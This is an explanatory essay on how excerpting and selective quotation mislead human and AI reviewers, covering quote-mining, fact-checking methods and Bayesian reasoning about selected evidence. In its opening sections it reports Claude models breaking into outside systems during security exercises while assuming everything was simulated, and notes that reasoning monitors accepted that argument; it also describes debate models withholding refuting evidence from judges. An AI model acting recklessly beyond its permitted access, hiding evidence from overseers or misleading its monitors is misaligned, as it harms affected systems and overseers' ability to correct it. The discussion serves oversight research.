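# Excerpts as Evidence: How Removing Context Helps or Misleads Human and AI Reviewers

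## What an excerpt is and how it reaches a reviewer

An excerpt is a passage that a reviewer sees without the rest of the text it came from. The text may be a trial record, a scientific paper or a log of an AI system's actions, and the reviewer may be a person or an AI system. Judges, historians and journalists have long worked from excerpts. People who check the behaviour of AI systems now do so routinely, because those systems produce more text than anyone can read. An excerpt can mislead a reviewer even when every word in it is accurate, but it can also help by leaving out material that would distract or bias them.

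Take an invented case. A company has an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and use software on its own, move a customer database to a new server overnight. The transcript of the job runs to 400 pages. In the morning a monitoring program passes three of the agent's sentences to an engineer, who must say whether the agent misbehaved:

- "I will switch off the audit log before I touch the customer table."
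- "Tuesday's backup is gone now."
- "I have left both of these out of the summary for the finance team."

From these three sentences alone, the engineer could fairly conclude that the agent destroyed data and hid what it had done. Two lines missing from the excerpt reverse that conclusion. On page 6, the database administrator had written, "Switch off the audit log during the move, it fills the disk, and delete Tuesday's backup, which is corrupt." Right after the third flagged sentence, the agent added, "They are in the engineers' report, with times." So the agent did what the administrator asked and told the people who needed to know.

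A program cut passages from the transcript, fixing where each one starts and stops, and then selected these three from thousands of candidates. Whoever or whatever does the selecting is the selector, so here the program was the selector as well as the cutter. The engineer, as reviewer, read the three passages and reached a verdict. Someone then acts on that verdict, perhaps by shutting the agent down.

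The steps are worth separating because each has its own remedy. Ending the excerpt one sentence later would have saved the agent. So would a selector that looked for instructions as well as confessions, or an engineer who was free to answer "cannot tell". If the company had only paused the agent, a wrong verdict would have lost the company only an hour. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, similarly treats finding passages and judging them as separate sources of error. In that system, a language model judges a claim using a packet of passages, and a program then checks its answer. If the model declares the claim supported or refuted but cannot point to at least one passage that it rated the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This is a sensible guard against unsupported verdicts,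 but it would not have helped the engineer, because her three passages all pointed the same way and the information she lacked was not among them.

### Four kinds of context

Context is anything outside the excerpt that affects what the excerpt means or how much it should count as evidence. The word covers at least four things, and a reviewer can have one of them in full while missing the others.

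The nearest context is the surrounding words, such as the agent's remark about the engineers' report. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests examining about five turns on either side of a moment of interest, and adds that this can be more useful than reading entire transcripts. Five turns would have included the agent's remark but not page 6, which was hundreds of pages away.

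Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that the evidence about a single choice by an agent is often scattered across messages, tool results and half-finished files. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset. This looks like routine cleanup, but it can change which population the final analysis describes, and a reader needs to know what the user wanted from the analysis to judge whether that matters.

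The record may also omit the circumstances of a statement, such as whether the administrator had the authority to order the deletion, whether the customer table was live or a practice copy, and whether the agent had reason to think it was in a test. Questions like these decided a real case in 2026, in which Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into outside systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that everything they touched was simulated. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards that belief and had acted recklessly. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what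 Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. The fuller reading made the verdict harsher in this case, the opposite of its effect in the database example.

Researchers sometimes withhold context from a reviewer on purpose. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human annotator checked AI judges on 30 test conversations. The annotator saw each conversation and the scoring rules, but not which model was under test or what the AI judge had decided. For one behaviour, the researchers also withheld whether they had inserted an explicit policy into the test. Hiding the judge's decision keeps the human check independent.

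The last kind of context is the rule by which someone chose the excerpt, which a reviewer can't recover by reading more of the source. Suppose the monitoring program reports a sentence only when it matches a short list of forbidden actions. Three hits in one night would then be evidence of a problem. If the company had instead set the program to send the three most alarming sentences from every transcript, it would send three even from a blameless run, and the engineer could learn nothing from their arrival alone. The same sentences could appear on her screen under either rule, so she needs to know which rule was used to decide how much weight to give them.

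More context does not always improve a reviewer's judgment. In the September assessment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs that the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough, because the researchers asked the copies directly but could count only what the model volunteered in the original run. Anthropic thinks that everything the model had already seen and done biased its view of each new piece of evidence, and that the copies avoided this bias because they saw only the excerpt.

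### Why reviewers work from excerpts

Reviewers see excerpts mostly because full records are too long to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a test in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up. One run produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of them came from helper agents to which the main agent had delegated work. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 10 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 80 working days to read them all.

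When Anthropic went looking for further break-ins, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, far too many for a human team to read. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A narrower investigation in July had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident because its selection left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access.

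Cost and attention are separate limits on review, though both often apply at once. A company can buy more computing, but people who understand the subject are scarce, and a reviewer must connect events far apart in a transcript. Pilditch and colleagues call this a human attention bottleneck and note that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts. Models have a similar problem, and Dubois and colleagues advise breaking long transcripts into pieces partly because automated readers tend to miss material in the middle of a long input. A well-chosen part can therefore be more useful to a reviewer than the whole transcript. Sun and colleagues built a method that groups the evidence in an agent's record by activity and gives a monitoring model an organised view of it. Across eight models, the monitors found consequential decisions and the evidence for them better with this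 view than with the original material in most settings, though not all.

Privacy rules may also keep a reviewer from reading everything, even one with the time and skill to do so. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher received only categories and percentages. This goes further than excerpting, which would at least show the reviewer a passage. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

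Anthropic removes text from the public version of a risk report when it expects the text would help people misuse its models or reveal commercially sensitive information. It gives the full version to an internal team and some outside reviewers, and asks them to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This is a good step because public readers cannot judge a cut without seeing what it removed, so someone who has seen both versions has to judge it for them.

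### Three places for AI

In the database case, a person reviews an AI system. The selector is a program, now often a language model too. AI can therefore be the system under review, the selector or the reviewer, and each role raises different problems.

When an AI is under review, it has also written much of the record, so a selector may pick passages in which the AI describes its own actions. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would not have caught what Mythos 5 did. The model had argued in its reasoning that nothing around it was real, and the monitor accepted the argument and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

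An AI that selects excerpts may leave out important context, and one that reviews them may misread them. One model often does both jobs. Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, has a judge model that reads a complete transcript. Petri's *Scorer* returns scores, a summary and quoted passages, and Anthropic describes researchers using such scores to pick out the most concerning transcripts for human review. A person who starts from those quotations is reading passages picked by a model that has already judged the transcript. That may be fine, but it isn't an independent second opinion. Pilditch and colleagues add that a judge model produces more text to interpret, can overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to verify.

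### What a verified quote establishes

Language models sometimes invent quotations. Dubois and colleagues report that models scanning transcripts at times claim something is present when it plainly is not, and that requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces such claims. A program can then check the citation, and a quotation that passes is called a verified quote.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that answered questions and backed each answer with a passage from a web page. While the model was quoting, the software let it produce only strings that occurred in the page, so it could not invent quotations. The quotations were partly meant to save labour, since a rater can check a short quotation much faster than a whole page.

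Later researchers let the model write freely and checked its quotations afterwards. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model that has read a story argues for one answer to a question about it and marks every passage it quotes. A program searches the story for those exact words and labels the quotation verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The judge never sees the story and has instructions to trust only verified quotations. Because the match is strict, an unverified quotation may be a real passage with a harmless copying error rather than an invented one.

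Even exact matching needs some conventions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of how well models detect false legal citations, counts only the words inside quotation marks, skips words in which a bracket marks a changed letter, and allows an ellipsis to stand for omitted text. Each rule is reasonable, but the ellipsis rule can allow a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. For example, "I have left both of these out of … the engineers' report" would pass as a quotation from the database transcript because both pieces occur there in that order, even though the agent had said the opposite.

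The check establishes that the words occur in the source. This rules out outright fabrication, and a program can do it with very little computation. It does not establish that the words mean what they seem to mean. Cutting real words so that they misrepresent their author is an old practice called quote-mining. In a transcript, the check may not even establish who wrote the words. Agents read files, web pages and other people's messages, which all end up in the record, and a simple search of the whole transcript will match a sentence from any of them.

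A match also doesn't establish that the words bear on the question. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), on legal citation, tests this separately. It instructs the checking model to determine first whether the quoted language appears on the cited page, and then whether that page supports the specific claim rather than merely discussing the same area of law. Checks on whether a cited work exists have the same limitation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification of references agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not assess whether a real work supported the claim attached to it. The researchers had a language model review the 31,980 doubtful cases, but accepted without review every reference that had passed the first check. This shortcut had worked on earlier data but failed on the new set.

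The hardest thing to establish about a quotation is that it represents the whole text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of quote check and studied the mistakes of human judges. In one arrangement, a single model argued for an answer, right or wrong, to a judge who could ask questions but could not read the story. When judges accepted a false answer, the most common cause, present in 74% of the errors, was that they could not get the key evidence from the model. Often the model had quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. A judge who cannot read the story cannot easily tell whether the model is hiding evidence.

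A match does give a location, which is useful when the reviewer may open the source. In the reports that Pilditch and colleagues generate, every label links back to the turns it came from. With such a link, the engineer could click on the third flagged sentence and immediately see the next one, but she would still have no particular reason to turn to page 6.

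## How cutting a passage changes what it says

The engineer in the database case misread the agent's third sentence because the excerpt stopped one sentence too early. Stopping early is one of several ways to change a passage's meaning while quoting every word accurately. Collectors of misleading quotations have documented many real cases, and most involve one or more of five operations.

### Five operations

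The simplest cut drops a qualifier. When a British parliamentary committee took evidence on homeopathy, the British Homeopathic Association quoted a paper as finding some evidence that the treatments worked better than placebo. It left out the caveats that came next, which were that the evidence was weak because the trials were poor and that the better trials were more likely to be negative.

Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies*, an online collection that sets misleading quotations beside their sources, includes a subtler case from Al Gore's 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. Gore wrote that sacrificing a Pacific yew, whose bark yields a cancer drug, to save a life seems an easy choice until one learns that "three trees must be destroyed for each patient treated". A magazine article in 2000 ended the quotation there and suggested that Gore found it hard to choose between trees and people.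 But in the rest of the sentence, Gore explains that only trees more than a hundred years old contain the drug and that very few are left, so he was weighing present patients against future ones.

Writers often raise an objection, sometimes as a question, to answer it, and a quotation can leave out the answer. Suppose an engineer writes, "Why keep the old safety test? No product has ever failed it. But that is because every team fixes its product before the test." Quoting only the first two sentences makes the engineer seem to oppose the test, when the full passage defends it.

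A pronoun can mislead when an excerpt leaves out what it refers to. In a 2010 talk, Bill Gates said that the world had 6.8 billion people and was heading for about 9 billion, and that with better vaccines and health care "we could lower that by, perhaps, 10 or 15 percent". Some anti-vaccine activists took "that" to mean the people now alive, which made Gates seem to want a billion fewer of them. He finished the sentence by saying that the population would still grow by about 1.3 billion. He meant the projected 9 billion, since 10% less than that is 8.1 billion, which is 1.3 billion more than 6.8 billion. Fallacy Files concedes that Gates could have been clearer and that some people may have honestly misread him.

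A quoter can also misstate what a passage refers to. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* traces one case to a 1981 magazine article by John Reader. Reader wrote that *Australopithecus afarensis* was the latest fossil put forward as the oldest evidence of humankind, and that not many "have held the stage for long". Robert Kofahl, in a book against evolution, dropped the first half and inserted "[fossil hominids]" into the second. This made Reader seem to say that science had discredited the fossils themselves, when he meant that people keep finding older ones.

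Joining two passages can create a statement that nobody made. A newspaper review called the film *Live Free or Die Hard* "hysterically overproduced and surprisingly entertaining", and an advertisement shortened this to "hysterically... entertaining". The cut makes "hysterically" modify a different word, and a checking program that lets an ellipsis stand for any omitted text would accept it. Some quotations don't mark the join at all. A 1990 book quotes Ben Bradlee, then editor of *The Washington Post*, as saying at a symposium that he cared about causes instead of news and that his paper did not print the truth. According to Fallacy Files, the first remark was his example of something it would be dangerous for journalists to say, and he made the second on another occasion.

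Cutting a passage can also make an author seem to hold a view that the author was only reporting. John Adams, the second US president, wrote in a letter that he had often been on the point of exclaiming that no world could be better than this one "if there were no Religion in it". He then called the exclamation fanatical and compared a world without religion to hell. People who cite Adams against religion quote only the exclamation. The example of the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes is less clear-cut. People quote his line that truth is the majority vote of the strongest nation as his settled view, but he was recalling what he used to say as a young man. He still thought it partly right, so the shortened quotation exaggerates his view without reversing it.

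### Darwin on the eye

The standard example of quote-mining comes from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin describes how the eye focuses at different distances, admits different amounts of light and corrects optical distortions. He writes that to suppose natural selection could have formed such an organ "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". TalkOrigins' *Claim CA113.1* (2001), an entry in a catalogue of creationist claims, reports that Scott Huse's 1996 book *The Collapse of Evolution* presents this sentence as an admission that evolution is inadequate.

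In the first edition, the next sentence begins "Yet reason tells me" and lists the conditions under which natural selection could have formed the eye. There must be a series of eyes from very simple to complex, each useful to its owner. Eyes must vary slightly and offspring must inherit the variations, which Darwin says is certainly the case. Some variations must help an animal as its conditions change. If all this holds, Darwin concludes, the difficulty of believing that natural selection formed the eye, "though insuperable by our imagination, can hardly be considered real". He then spends three more pages on plausible intermediate stages, with examples from living animals.

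So Darwin is describing a first impression that he thinks is wrong. Someone reading the whole paragraph can tell from the word "seems" that he is making a concession and will reply to it. When the reply is cut, "I freely confess" sounds like a real confession.

Darwin kept revising the passage on the eye, and Darwin Online lets readers compare its wording across six editions. In 1861 he added a sentence saying that common sense had also rejected the idea that the sun stands still and the world turns. This makes his argument harder to miss, because it compares the eye's evolution to another idea that sounded absurd but was true. The TalkOrigins correction makes a small error by citing the 1872 edition but giving the wording of the first two. This doesn't affect the argument, but it would confuse anyone who looked for the quotation in the 1872 edition.

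Two quotation websites show that an accurate quotation can mislead more than an inaccurate one. QuoteProject gives Darwin's famous sentence about the eye alone, exactly as he first published it, and says he was sceptical that natural selection could produce an eye. Quotewise gives the same opening, then an ellipsis, then Darwin's conclusion that the difficulty "should not be considered subversive of the theory", so its readers learn his actual view. But Quotewise omits "freely" from "I freely confess" and an "as" from the conclusion. A strict word-for-word check would therefore reject Quotewise's fair version and accept QuoteProject's misleading one.

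### What counts as quote-mining

Zwicky (2011), in *Mining back-formations*, reproduces an account that dates the term "quote mining" to mid-1990s newsgroup posts by scientists and their supporters complaining about creationists. The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky had already made this complaint in 1973, when he wrote that he and his colleagues had been amazed to read themselves quoted as if they secretly opposed evolution.

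The origin of "contextomy", which means the same thing, is less certain. The usual story is that the journalist Milton Mayer coined it to describe Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Streicher printed truncated passages from the Talmud that seemed to recommend greed and murder. Paul Boller and John George credited Mayer with the word in 1989, but Fallacy Files' *In the Mailbox* (2011) reports that a search found no place where he used it. Others cite his book *They Thought They Were Free*.

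In two 2005 papers on contextomy, communication professor Matthew McGlone found that the false impression left by a misleading excerpt can persist even after people read the original quotation in context. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to show a reviewer the excerpt before the source.

A word-for-word check can catch a false attribution, where the named person never said the words, but not quote-mining, where the person did say them. The Bradlee quotation falls somewhere between the two because he said both parts, but never as a single statement.

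All quotation removes words from their context, as Fallacy Files points out, but quote-mining, unlike honest shortening, also changes their meaning. A good test is whether a reader of the excerpt would draw the same conclusion as a reader of the source. The Quotewise version of Darwin passes this test and the QuoteProject version fails. Because the test doesn't depend on the quoter's intent, it also applies to a program that cuts a transcript at fixed intervals, which can change a passage's meaning even though it has no intentions.

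Whether an excerpt misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. Darwin's sentence saying that it seems absurd to suppose natural selection formed the eye is good evidence of his prose style, or of which objections he took seriously, but bad evidence of what he believed about the eye. A person or program selecting an excerpt needs the reviewer's question to determine which neighbouring sentences matter.

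People who have read the full source can still disagree about what a passage means. In a television interview before the Iraq war, US Vice President Dick Cheney said of Saddam Hussein, "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Opponents of the war quoted this as a claim that Iraq already had such weapons. Fallacy Files argues that Cheney meant a weapons programme, because the rest of the interview is about Iraq's efforts to build them. Cheney later said that he had misspoken. One reader of the site replied that Cheney had been deliberately ambiguous so that people would hear the stronger claim. Fallacy Files makes the stronger case, but the full interview did not settle the question for everyone. A fair excerpt from an ambiguous source should leave its reader about as unsure as the full source would.

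### How true words imply something false

People infer more from a sentence than it strictly states. The philosopher Paul Grice attributed this to listeners' assumptions about speakers, for example that they give as much information as is needed and have grounds for what they say. Such an inference is called an implicature. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Readers infer that the fight came first, and often that it caused the decision. If John had decided before the fight, both parts of the sentence would be true, but these inferences would be false.

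Quoting a sentence adds an implication of its own. Someone who quotes a sentence as evidence of Darwin's view implies that he held that view and didn't take it back in the next line. This implication is unwritten, so a fact-checker who goes through the text sentence by sentence never checks it. They accept the statement that Darwin called the idea seemingly absurd, because he did.

Chan and colleagues' argument concerns fact-checking systems in which a language model translates a claim into formal logic and a program tests whether it follows from known facts. If such a system's only fact is that tariffs on France will rise by 10%, it will approve the claim that tariffs on either France or some other European countries will rise by 10%, because in logic "A or B" is true whenever A is. A reader would take the claim to mean that other countries might face the rise too, which the system's facts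 don't support. Even the statement that tariffs on France may rise is misleading, because readers infer that they may not.

One proposed remedy is claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, the system checks each one, and the claim's score is the share that are true. This would suit excerpts well. For the agent's sentence "Tuesday's backup is gone now", a model might list four conclusions: that a backup had existed, that the agent deleted it, that nobody had told it to, and that the company lost usable data. The full transcript supports the first two and contradicts the others, so the sentence scores 0.5.

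The method is still a proposal, and the simple average looks like a weak point. If the model listed eight harmless true conclusions beside the two false ones, the score would rise to 0.8 even though the sentence was just as misleading. A reviewer would learn more from the worst conclusion on the list than from the average. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may generate irrelevant conclusions or ones that reflect social biases. They also consider the simpler option of showing users the logical steps and letting them decide, but doubt that many people would inspect the steps or notice the problem.

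*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, accepts this argument as a real limit on what logic can do, and adds that an operation on a text can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies. The limit matters less for arithmetic. VeriFin, a system described in the survey, checks financial claims against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But reviewers usually use excerpts to answer questions about what an author meant or why an agent acted, which are much less like arithmetic.

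### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

If a sentence loses its meaning outside its surroundings, one remedy is to edit the missing parts back in. This is stand-alone rewriting, which language-processing researchers call decontextualization. The agent's third sentence, "I have left both of these out of the summary for the finance team", shows how it works:

1. Find the words that depend on the surroundings. Here they are "I", "both of these" and "the summary".
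2. Look up in the source what each of them refers to.
3. Put those references into the sentence.
4. Check that the new sentence means the same on its own as the old one did in its place.

The result might read, "The database agent left the audit-log shutdown and the deletion of Tuesday's backup out of its summary of the move for the finance team." This is accurate and can be understood on its own, but it makes the engineer's problem worse, because the accusation is now explicit and the agent's report to the engineers is still missing. Resolving references restores what the pronoun referred to but does little about the other four operations. Kekatos and colleagues note that a rewritten claim may still not specify the period, population, measure or data version, all of which someone would need to check a claim such as "unemployment is falling".

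The rewriter can make the sentence fairer by adding context, such as the engineers' report, the administrator's instruction, and the fact that the backup was corrupt. But each addition gives the checker something else to verify, and one wrong detail makes the whole sentence false even if the agent's original remark was accurate. With enough additions, the reviewer is reading someone else's summary of the transcript, which the excerpt was supposed to avoid. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) cites Gunjal and Durrett's 2024 work on "molecular facts", which are claims rewritten to be self-contained. They are meant to add only enough to a bare "atomic" fact to make its meaning unambiguous.

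The second step, rewriting the excerpt to stand alone, is the dangerous one because the rewriter has to interpret the source. Kofahl's insertion "[fossil hominids]" misidentified what the source was referring to, and readers trusted it because it looked like a clarification. His brackets did show what he had added. When a language model returns a new sentence, its additions are unmarked, and a program can't match the sentence word for word against the source. It is safer to show the reviewer the original words alongside the rewrite, with the additions marked.

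### Splitting a text into claims

Many automated fact-checkers split a text into short claims, check each one separately and report the share that is true. The score depends heavily on how the text is split. A text with one false statement scores 75% if the splitter produces four claims, but 90% if it divides the true parts more finely and produces ten.

Splitting can also hide an error. Huang describes a text that gives a false detail about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting model replaces that detail with his correct date of birth, the checker finds a true claim and credits the text with something it never stated.

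Huang proposes three measures of a split to catch such problems: whether the claims together cover the original, whether the original supports each claim, and whether the claims avoid repeating one another. A splitter that returns the whole text does well on the first two and gets zero on the third. Huang's trained model applied these measures with 99% accuracy on its own test data, compared with 90% to 94% for existing models. On MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 72%, while the best of the others reached 94%. Huang built the faulty examples in the test data mostly by deleting claims or borrowing them from elsewhere, so the high score is probably weak evidence that the model can catch subtler distortions.

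Coverage is the most useful of the three for catching a misleading cut, since a split that omitted Darwin's reply would fail it. But coverage is measured over the full set of claims, so it doesn't protect a reviewer who receives only one claim from a selector, however good the split was.

Kekatos and colleagues call the evidence on splitting mixed. Splitting can improve accuracy, but it also introduces noise and sometimes makes verification harder. They found no work that states the conditions under which splitting a text preserves its truth. For excerpts, this is a reason to split only after someone has decided which sentences belong together.

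### Quotations altered by AI assistants

AI assistants also change the words they quote. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

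The accuracy figure covers both factual errors and direct quotations that didn't match their source. Significant errors in quotations therefore affected at most 20% of all answers, though the rate could be higher among answers that contained a quotation. The journalists rated answers that drew on their own organisations' work, so they knew the sources well but also had a stake in the result. The answers came from free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and current models are several generations newer. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

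EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, sets the standard that quotations should match the source's words exactly. The errors it lists include inventing a quotation, altering one and naming the wrong speaker. It treats omitting an important detail or viewpoint separately, as a failure of context, so an assistant that quoted only Darwin's sentence about absurdity would meet the standard for quotations.

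When asked in the study whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France broadcast but changed the tense of a remark and added "no, no" to the end. A word-for-word check would have caught those changes. But Gemini also presented the satirical broadcast's jokes as reporting, which would have misled readers just as badly even if every word had been exact.

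## How selection changes what a true quotation proves

A quotation can keep its exact words and original meaning and still mislead, because someone picked it over the other sentences in the source. Suppose a vendor wants to sell a company an AI agent that manages customer accounts. After a week's trial, the vendor sends the company's reviewer three genuine, complete sentences from the transcript. In each one, the agent checks a customer's record before changing it. These sentences are weak evidence that the agent is careful if the vendor would have found and sent similar ones even if the agent were careless.

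### Updating on being shown a quotation

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when evidence arrives. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When a selector has chosen the evidence, the ratio becomes:

P(the selector shows these sentences, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the selector shows these sentences, if the claim is false)

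Both probabilities depend on the selector's rule for choosing sentences. A reviewer should update on the fact that this selector showed these sentences, not only that the source contains them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes this point with a coin in his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker chose to report all the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

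The same essay uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find money, and the host opens another, revealing an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room in each of the following cases, but the chance of winning by switching to the remaining door depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, switching wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, and it happens to be empty, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the door with the money, switching always loses.

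Rudolf Carnap's "requirement of total evidence" is a more general version of this principle. It holds that a scientist's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence available at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the requirement to his 1950 work. A reviewer who has only three sentences of a transcript can meet it without seeing the rest, but she must take into account whatever she knows about who chose the sentences and how.

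In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Patrick Suppes objected to the requirement that an inference use all the available evidence, because many working statistical methods leave some out to stay manageable. He also noted that deductive logic has no such requirement. A valid deduction from an excerpt stays valid whatever the rest of the source contains, but a probable inference may no longer hold once the reviewer reads more. Suppes is right about statistical practice, and excerpting also leaves evidence out. But a reviewer who discards sentences at random loses only precision, while one who receives sentences that a vendor picked for their content may also end up with a biased estimate, unless she allows for how they were picked.

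### The same three sentences under different rules

Suppose ten sentences in the trial transcript bear on whether the agent is careful. Each sentence has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the agent is careful and 0.4 if it is careless, since even a careless agent checks some records. The sentences are independent, and the reviewer starts at even odds.

If the reviewer draws three of the ten at random, the probability that all three are favourable is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a careful agent and 0.4³ = 0.064 for a careless one. Three favourable draws therefore have a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to 89%.

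Now suppose the vendor shows three favourable sentences whenever the transcript contains at least three. All the reviewer learns is that there were at least three to find. The probability of exactly k favourable sentences out of ten is the number of ways to choose k from ten, times pᵏ, times (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where p is 0.8 or 0.4. It is easiest to work out the cases in which the vendor falls short and subtract them from 1:

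| Favourable sentences | Ways to choose them | Probability if careful | Probability if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0060 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0000041 | 0.0403 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0000737 | 0.1209 |
| 2 or fewer | | 0.0000779 | 0.1673 |
| 3 or more | | 0.9999 | 0.8327 |

The ratio is 0.9999 ÷ 0.8327, or about 1.2, so the reviewer's probability rises only to 55%. Even a careless agent would have given the vendor enough material five times in six. If the vendor had failed to produce three sentences, that would have been far more informative, with a ratio of about 1 to 2,150 against the agent.

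Finally, suppose the reviewer knows that the vendor shows every favourable sentence, and the vendor shows three. The other seven must then be unfavourable:

- If the agent is careful: 120 × 0.8³ × 0.2⁷ = 0.00079
- If the agent is careless: 120 × 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ = 0.215

The ratio is about 1 to 273, and the probability that the agent is careful falls to 0.4%. The 120 ways of choosing three sentences from ten cancel out of the ratio. Each favourable sentence doubles the odds that the agent is careful, so the three together multiply them by 8, as in the random draw. But each of the seven unfavourable sentences divides the odds by three. Under this rule, the vendor needs at least seven favourable sentences to help its case, because six give a ratio of 0.8 and seven give 4.7.

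*Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) distinguishes incremental support from overall support. Evidence gives a hypothesis incremental support when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Overall support is the probability of the hypothesis given all the evidence. Each of the vendor's sentences gives incremental support to the claim that the agent is careful, but the claim's overall support can still be close to zero.

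The numbers are invented, and real sentences are rarely independent. If the three sentences all described the same check, even a random draw would give a ratio closer to 2 than to 8. Such overlap weakens the evidence under every rule, but the rules still differ.

### When the advocate stops, and when the rule is unknown

A vendor who sends every favourable sentence might send them one at a time. After the third, the reviewer knows only that at least three exist, so the ratio is 1.2. If the vendor then says there are no more, that statement alone lowers the ratio to 1 in 273. Yudkowsky describes this pattern in a comment under his essay, saying that the listener's probability rises with each point an advocate makes and falls sharply when the advocate stops.

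The reason an advocate stops giving arguments matters too. Another commenter imagined lightning striking the advocate before he could give a single reason, and argued that the listener should then stay at almost exactly even odds. Similarly, the absence of a fourth quotation in a report means nothing if the template only has room for three, but may mean a great deal if the room is unlimited. The two reports could look identical.

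Often the reviewer doesn't know the rule at all. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the vendor drew three sentences at random or picked three favourable ones. It is tempting to average the ratios of 8 and 1.2 and get 4.6. The right method averages the probabilities first:

- If the agent is careful: (0.512 + 0.9999) ÷ 2 = 0.756
- If the agent is careless: (0.064 + 0.8327) ÷ 2 = 0.448

The ratio is 1.7, much closer to the figure for picked sentences, because three favourable sentences are themselves evidence of picking. Averaged over careful and careless agents, a vendor who picks will produce them 92% of the time and a random draw only 29% of the time. So a reviewer with even a moderate suspicion of cherry-picking should heavily discount a uniformly favourable set.

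Yudkowsky warns, however, against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. People who dislike an argument have often followed the dispute for years and already know the best points on their own side, so hearing the other side's case gives them no reason to imagine undiscovered points in their favour. The caution about one-sided evidence applies mainly to people who are new to a subject, as most reviewers are with an unfamiliar transcript.

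### Why a sceptical reader can force disclosure

If readers know that advocates select their evidence, advocates have to take that into account. Two economists worked out the consequences in 1981 and reached a surprisingly optimistic result.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then infer from silence that a box holds 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 also gains by speaking, then a seller with 98, and so on down. Buyers end up taking silence to mean an empty box and "at least six" to mean exactly six. Economists call this process unravelling.

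Grossman showed that, under his assumptions, a law forcing sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, even when the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

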